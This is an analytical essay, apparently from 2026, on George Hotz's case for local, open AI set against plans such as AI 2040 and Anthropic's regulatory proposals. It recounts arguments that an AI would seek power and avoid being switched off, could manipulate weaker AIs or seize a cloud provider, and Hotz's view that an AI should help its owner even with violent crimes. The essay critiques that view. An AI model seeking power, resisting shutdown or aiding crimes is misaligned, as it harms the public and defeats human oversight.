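### Would your own AI be on your side?

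Leahy asked Hotz whether, if given a language model and a computer to run it on, he could make the model impossible to trick into breaking its rules. Hotz said no, but argued that a machine can be on your side and still be fooled, as a friend can. That distinction is fair, but it offers little reassurance in a fight, because a stronger AI could manipulate a loyal one. Hotz agreed that a weaker intelligence can never stand up to a stronger one.

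Leahy then used chess to explain why an AI might seek power that nobody told it to want. A chess program will usually trade a pawn for a queen because a queen can do more, not because it likes queens. In the same way, energy, resources and staying switched on will be useful to an AI with almost any goal. Hotz first objected that humans crave power because of how they evolved, and that AIs will not share that history. He later withdrew the objection and called power-seeking inevitable in the right kind of system, but he was relying on rivals to stop it. He said an AI a hundred times smarter than people could take over Microsoft's entire cloud unless Microsoft had an equally powerful one checking its security.

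Leahy asked why Hotz's own AI would not manipulate him. Hotz admitted he could not stop it. He said he would treat it as an equal, lobby for its rights and hope for the best, and he thought that people who tried to confine an AI would make it hate them. Leahy admired his consistency but expected an AI to be indifferent to kindness unless somebody had worked out how to make it care.

This weakened Hotz's case more than anything said about Somalia, because it meant he could only hope his own AI would be loyal. By July 2026 he was nonetheless describing a local AI that never refuses its owner.

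### The AI 2040 consortium

That description was part of his attack on *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for the kind of coordination Leahy had wanted. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. An international body called the Consortium steers research so that most improvement comes from added computing power instead of better algorithms, which makes progress easier to control because data centers are easier to detect than new algorithms. Governments also agree on severe limits on AI progress and robot production. A Citizen's Dividend shares out the gains, and the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s.

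In *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau called the plan a "compute treaty". It includes public research, auctioned permits and "mutually assured compute destruction", a name borrowed from nuclear deterrence.

Hotz called the Consortium "world government with sci-fi characteristics". He predicted that people would never see the money but would get a bigger nanny state that takes their GPUs "like how FDR stole the gold". In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to sell most of their gold to the government at a fixed price.

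Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered this sort of charge in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The plan mainly regulates specialized chips such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000, so nobody would need a license for a phone or a laptop. People also couldn't easily get around the rules by combining many small chips. The largest successful training run on scattered computers had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of the leading models.

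Alexander is convincing about phones, but Hotz wants ordinary people to own the kind of machine the plan would regulate. The plan would almost certainly cover the tiny corp's $10 million computer. The 0.1 percent figure partly supports Hotz, because it means people left with unregulated hardware could not train a competitor to government-approved models. Roosevelt's order also had exemptions, including jewelry and up to $100 in gold coin.

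"World government" is still an exaggeration. The plan depends on two rival states that keep their own armies and watch each other, which is a kind of balance of power, though it excludes private citizens. Hotz would do better to ask who would make the Consortium's decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, praised the plan's openness about how companies train AI, but objected that it has a lot of detail about making computing power visible to governments and no procedures for deciding anything.

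In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman added that the plan overlooks how AI could concentrate power inside China's party-state. He also doubted that an American president could carry out the plan, because Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and private companies own the laboratories. Those obstacles would also protect Americans from the Consortium, and a president who got around them would be much closer to the concentrated power Hotz fears.

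### "My Empire of Dirt"

By November Hotz was more worried about Anthropic, which he accused in "My Empire of Dirt" of wanting a singleton. He explained that he had not believed in AI doom because he thought nobody capable would be stupid enough to "summon the demon" and expect it to serve them, but he now thought such people existed. He warned that a fully automated economy would not need Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, or its researchers, or the US government, which he called the biggest sucker in the situation.

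He expected a third world war because other countries would refuse to submit, and he linked to a 13 November post called "First Strike". If the war lasted more than a year, he expected China and its allies to win because they can produce more. Linking to a 1 November post called "Pray for Chaos", he called such a war "the good outcome" because he thought it less horrifying than a single power that could end all violence by magic. He had given Leahy the same ranking three years earlier.

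A state that believes its rival is about to become unbeatable may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. This is a reasonable argument for expecting war, but it doesn't make war inevitable. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and neither it nor the Soviet Union started a war over them, though the Soviet Union did build its own.

Anthropic denies that it wants to be a singleton. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company's "Race to the Top" means adopting safer practices and making rivals copy them, not hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. He also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Hotz accuses him of pursuing.

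Amodei admitted a tension in the strategy, which works better if Anthropic is in the lead, even though being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and he wants to keep restricting chip exports to China. So he rejects a singleton run by his company but wants democracies to stay ahead. Hotz's prediction of war assumes only that people in Beijing won't find this distinction reassuring, and that assumption may be right.

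### Who controls the controllers?

In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Hotz enjoyed imagining Vice President JD Vance's reaction. The government moved quickly that month. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. An executive order had also created a voluntary arrangement for officials to see new models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that this amounted to licensing in practice.

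These events are good evidence for Hotz's fourth premise, that controls concentrate power. Officials cut off everyone who relied on those two models, and they could not have done the same to a model already on people's own machines. But the episode also shows that in June the leading AI company was still subject to the state. The government used a power it already had, which blocking new safety laws would not have removed. A law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might have limited that power.

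Amodei's November proposals for a law include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reported Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported that the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", a term for an industry controlling its regulator and using the rules against competitors.

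Anthropic does have a motive to call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for one in September. Karpf shares Hotz's suspicion of Amodei but wants stronger public regulation, the opposite of Hotz's remedy.

Some of the proposals would burden Anthropic more than its rivals. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one, which would mostly slow down whoever is ahead. But audits and resident evaluators are easier for a rich company to afford, and a developer that publishes its weights can't recall them if an evaluator later objects. The law could entrench Anthropic even if Amodei is sincere, depending mostly on how large a developer has to be before the rules apply.

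### A pause without a center

On 30 November, Hotz said he would support a pause if one could happen by magic, which conceded the danger but not the remedy. He wrote that he would rather take his chances with Nature, which can be unforgiving, than with "Psychopaths, who are tyrannical and cruel". He also wished for better institutions, staffed by people like Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, whose essay he linked to.

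In his reply to Alexander, Buterin rejected a plan in which a supposedly safe company seeks a decisive lead, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*. He preferred open access to models, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Hotz's praise suggests he could accept some oversight if he trusted the people in charge and others could check them.

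AI 2040 does not meet Hotz's condition, because it would require two governments to monitor and control nearly all serious computing power. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and the slower pace he favors would still give officials a veto over training. Anthropic needed no enforcer when it decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but that is a short pause.

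The closest proposal is SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in which a company stops building dangerous AI and urges the others to stop too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defended it as the obvious thing to do for anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone. Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigning mainly for companies to stop on their own.

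SURA creates no new authority and takes no one's GPUs. But if three companies are in the lead and the most careful one stops, the other two are each closer to the decisive advantage that Hotz fears. For SURA to work without an enforcer, all three would have to stop and trust one another not to resume in secret. In 2023 Hotz told Yudkowsky that rival AIs could never trust one another that way, and he told Leahy that large groups of people could do so only under a tyranny.

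## Can open models and privately owned hardware keep AI power spread out?

In July 2026, Hotz attacked *AI 2040*, calling its scheme "Plan A, for autocracy" and proposing "Plan L, for local" instead. Under Plan L, everyone's AI would be local, always work on its owner's behalf and never refuse a request. The plan needs no agreement among companies or governments.

### An AI that never refuses its owner

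Most of Hotz's examples are small annoyances. He wants an assistant that finds him the cheapest hotel room despite the pop-ups and resort fees, and he doesn't trust an AI to do this if the company behind it partners with a booking site. If he buys a cheap Kindle that shows ads, he wants to plug it into his computer and have the AI remove them. He wants his printer to print his resume without an app that tries to sell him ink. These examples are persuasive because a company that runs an assistant for millions of people can earn money from the businesses its customers are trying to bargain with, and the customers can't easily tell.

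Hotz applies the principle even to serious crimes, including violent ones. He compares AI to a gun and thinks it should not argue with its owner. ChatGPT refused to help him with an invented crime, and he counted the refusal as a failed alignment test. He doesn't expect any company to offer an AI that would help, and he admitted that he wouldn't want the legal trouble if he ran a company serving a model. This is why he thinks a fully loyal AI has to run locally.

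The comparison with guns is imperfect because a gun adds force to a plan its owner already has, while an AI can supply the plan, the knowledge and the labor, and one owner can run many copies of it. Hotz is in effect relying on the law to punish people after they do harm. That can work for a crime with a few victims and a culprit the police can find, but it works poorly when someone can attack thousands of strangers from another country.

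### Attackers with open models

Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The attackers use software that security teams designed to test their own defenses. They run it on "cheap, capable open models" or on closed models they access through illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, reportedly played a part in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. Attackers were therefore able to use closed models too, but open models gave them a cheap alternative that no company can switch off.

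Some of the agency's findings support Hotz. It found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their tools were easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Defenders can also use an AI that finds a forgotten password in minutes. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected capable open models to make it easier to build tools for both defense and attack.

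But David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defenses are not yet reliable. Good practice also protects only the organizations that follow it. A week after the agency described the rise in attacks, it warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, even though the test had no deliberately planted flaw. Open models will probably be able to do this within a year or so, if they can't already.

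Hotz answers that people can survive a cyberwar. On 30 November he wrote that he was not scared of one "as long as it stays cyber". The internet is only about 50 years old, and nobody needs it to eat or breathe. He thought the disruption might be on the scale of COVID if attackers gained a large advantage for a while, and he joked that it might be a bit of a vacation.

The condition he attached may not hold. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Food deliveries, hospitals and water systems now depend on computers, so a long failure could kill people even if every attack took place on a network.

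His reply also leaves out biological weapons. A pathogen would spread whatever happened to the internet, and vaccines take months to make and distribute. Hotz expected amateur bomb-makers to fail for lack of materials. A biological attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, but these become smaller obstacles as AI gets better at guiding practical work.

OpenAI researchers tested part of this risk before the company released its open-weights model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace and colleagues, describes how they trained the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its threshold for high risk, and was at most slightly more capable than existing open models. The test was sensible, but its reassuring result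 applies to a 2025 model, and open models have improved a great deal since.

Filtering training data may offer a compromise between an AI that refuses its owner and one that helps with anything. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the data before training their models. The models still lacked this knowledge after extensive retraining, though they could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Such an AI could obey its owner completely and still be little help in a biological attack. But developers have to choose to filter the data, and one that doesn't can undo much of the benefit.

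### Sutskever's argument against openness

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a different argument against openness in an email to the other founders in early 2016, shortly after they announced the company. He argued in the email, which Simon Willison later quoted on his blog, that openness would be dangerous if there was a hard takeoff, meaning a very rapid increase in AI capability, and safe AI was more difficult to build than unsafe AI. Publishing everything would then help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware, who could use everyone else's results and skip the safety work. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though he thought sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

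The argument is much weaker if takeoff is slow. An unscrupulous builder might then gain a few months' lead, but everyone else would have the same published work and some time to respond. Hotz's case for openness therefore depends on his first premise, that there will be no hard takeoff, and by November 2026 he was less sure of it. If much better software could suddenly multiply what existing chips can do, as he now fears, publishing it would give the largest advantage to whoever owns the most chips. In 2023 he told Leahy that he would put that kind of discovery on GitHub.

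Keeping AI research secret can also be dangerous, because the laboratory that makes a breakthrough may itself be unscrupulous. But Sutskever was right that publishing software does not make people equal if their hardware is unequal.

### What it takes to run Kimi at home

Kimi K3.1, which Hotz runs at home, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The memory needed to hold them is

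number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

At two bytes each, a common precision, the model would need 5.6 terabytes (TB). Moonshot publishes most of the weights in a compressed format that averages 4.25 bits, or about 0.53 bytes, which gives

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.53 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.5 TB.

Hyperstack, which rents out GPUs, measured the earlier Kimi K3 at 1.56 TB, including all its parts. K3.1 Pro is the same size, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

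Few people have a computer with that much fast memory. Udinmwen described an $11,000 tinybox with four gaming cards (*Tinybox pairs an older 32-core EPYC processor with DDR4 memory*, 2026). Amir reported that a far larger one sold out in three days at $60,000 and that the price then rose by $29,000 (*Tiny Corp's refurbished MI300X tinybox packs 768GB of HBM*, 2026). The table compares these with other desktop machines, using prices from TechRadar's *Tiny's new AI workstation is anything but*.

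| Machine | Fast memory | Share of Kimi's 1.56 TB | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| tinybox with four gaming cards | 64 GB | 4% | $11,000 |
| tinybox Red Kimi | 128 GB | 8% | $30,000 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 33% | $22,299 |
| Nvidia DGX Station | 748 GB | 48% | about $91,100 |
| tinybox with four refurbished MI300X cards | 768 GB | 49% | $60,000, then $89,000 |
| AMD Threadripper Halo Station, due in 2027 | up to 2.6 TB | all of it | about $150,000 |

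Even two of the $89,000 tinyboxes would fall slightly short. The tiny corp designed the $30,000 Red Kimi to get around this by keeping the model on 16 solid-state drives, which are much cheaper than memory but slower. This is possible because Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, made up largely of separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. For each token (a short piece of text), it uses 104 billion parameters, or about 55 GB of weights.

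The drives can deliver 238 GB per second, enough for about four tokens per second, but the tiny corp advertises 40. At 40 tokens per second, the drives could supply only about 6 GB of the 55 GB each token needs, so the other 49 GB would have to come from graphics memory, which holds 8 percent of the model. As TechRadar explained, this could work if the model uses the same experts repeatedly or the company compresses the weights further, but the company has not published its method.

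A determined enthusiast can run one of the best open models at home, slowly, for about the price of a car. A school or a small business could afford to run it well. That spreads power, though it falls short of everybody owning an AI this good, and hardware prices have been rising. In February, Ars Technica's *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes* (2026) blamed demand from AI for rising memory prices, which hit hobbyists hardest. Companies building data centers are competing for the same parts that Plan L needs.

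### Running a model is not training one

Hotz also wanted people to train their own models, which takes far more hardware than running them. Spheron estimates that retraining all of a model's weights takes about four times the memory of running it, or more than 6 TB for Kimi. Training a small set of added weights instead takes less memory, about 1.5 times that of running the model. Owners need to do at least this to change how a model behaves, because running Kimi on their own hardware does not remove the behavior Moonshot trained into it.

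Training such a model from the beginning is much harder. A common estimate of the calculations required is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. If Kimi learned from 20 trillion tokens, that would be

6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations.

A computer that sustained one petaflop, the unit of computing power Hotz set out to make cheap, would need about 400 years to do the initial training. The tiny corp's $10 million exabox would need nearly five months if it sustained the thousand petaflops its name implies. A university might manage that, but the estimate leaves out failed experiments and later training by trial and error.

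Open weights also don't include everything a rival would need. Moonshot has not disclosed the training datasets for Kimi K3, according to NVIDIA's description of the model. It did release a technical report and some of its training tools along with the weights, according to its statement in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 Open Day"). The company also said that it had trained K3 with limited computing power by getting about 2.5 times as much out of each unit. This supports the hope Hotz expressed in 2022 that clever use of resources could make up for having fewer of them. But richer laboratories can read the same report and apply the methods to more chips.

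Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that hackers in the 1970s spread computing power by replacing IBM's giant machines with small, cheap ones, whereas AI systems have been getting bigger and more expensive. The essay shares Hotz's view that no one should have a monopoly on intelligence, but it relies on checks and balances and on choices by legislators and institutions to prevent one. If hardware keeps giving the largest owners an advantage, people who want power spread out will need some of those institutions, even though Hotz has little trust in them.

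### How far behind are open models?

The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reported that Kimi scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models. In Hotz's test on the compiler assignment, Astra 6.2 beat both Kimi and Opus.

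A delay of some months is tolerable if progress is steady, because everyone soon gets what the leaders have now. But the delay could be decisive if AI starts improving itself quickly. The leading labs also have models they haven't released.

The supply of open models also depends on a handful of companies. In November, Hotz thanked four laboratories for staying open. Three of them (Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek) are Chinese, and the fourth, Thinking Machines, is American. Any of these companies could stop publishing new models, and the Chinese government could tell the Chinese ones to stop. People who owned last year's model would still have an AI that served their interests, but it would fall further behind newer models each month.

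Washington can also reduce the supply. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. The Business Times reported in November in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

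China is developing substitute chips. Huawei's computers can already run K3.1 Pro, and TechNode carried a report that DeepSeek plans to train its next model on Huawei chips. Until such chips are good and plentiful enough, a rule meant to slow China will also slow the development of the models that Hotz and other Americans run at home.

### Who profits from openness?

Hotz thinks safety is mostly an excuse for opposing open models. In July 2026 he argued that AI will create enormous value but the leading laboratories "won't capture it", because progress comes mainly from cheaper computing rather than anything special the laboratories do. He called this his main argument against the companies' valuations and linked to his February 2025 post "Nobody will profit". He had also written about the valuations in his June 2026 post "The doom justifies the valuation". On this view, the laboratories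 have to persuade investors that they alone can build something world-changing, and a free model of similar quality undermines that claim.

The economic argument is plausible, because if customers can get almost the same work from a free model, a closed laboratory can charge only for the difference. In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach (2026) cites an open Chinese model that matched Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 on some tests and cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Sonnet. Dubach also reported that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, roughly the share of revenue left after the cost of running its models, fell from 40 to 33 percent in 2025.

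But this argument is hard to reconcile with Hotz's fear of a singleton. If AI stays a commodity, Anthropic cannot use it to dominate the world, and if Anthropic might dominate the world, investors have a reason to value it highly. Hotz could answer that AI is a commodity now but might stop being one, but then investors in the laboratories are partly betting on the outcome he fears. Cheap models also would not spread power very far if a few companies owned the computers that run them.

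Supporters of openness also have commercial motives. In July, Nvidia and 24 other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Dellinger (2026), in *Nvidia's CEO Wants to Support Open AI Models So Bad*, attributed the letter to self-interest. Nvidia sells chips no matter whose models run on them, while Meta and Microsoft are trying to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not sign, were warning about the security risks of Chinese open models that compete with their own.

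Hotz has a financial interest in his position too. His company, the tiny corp, named a $30,000 computer after an open model and advertises the lack of a cloud service in tinygrad's *tinybox* documentation. Every good open model gives people another reason to buy its computers, and a law against such models would ruin much of its business. But Hotz published the core of his argument a month before he founded the company, so he didn't invent it to sell computers. Similarly, Amodei worked on AI safety for years before he co-founded Anthropic.
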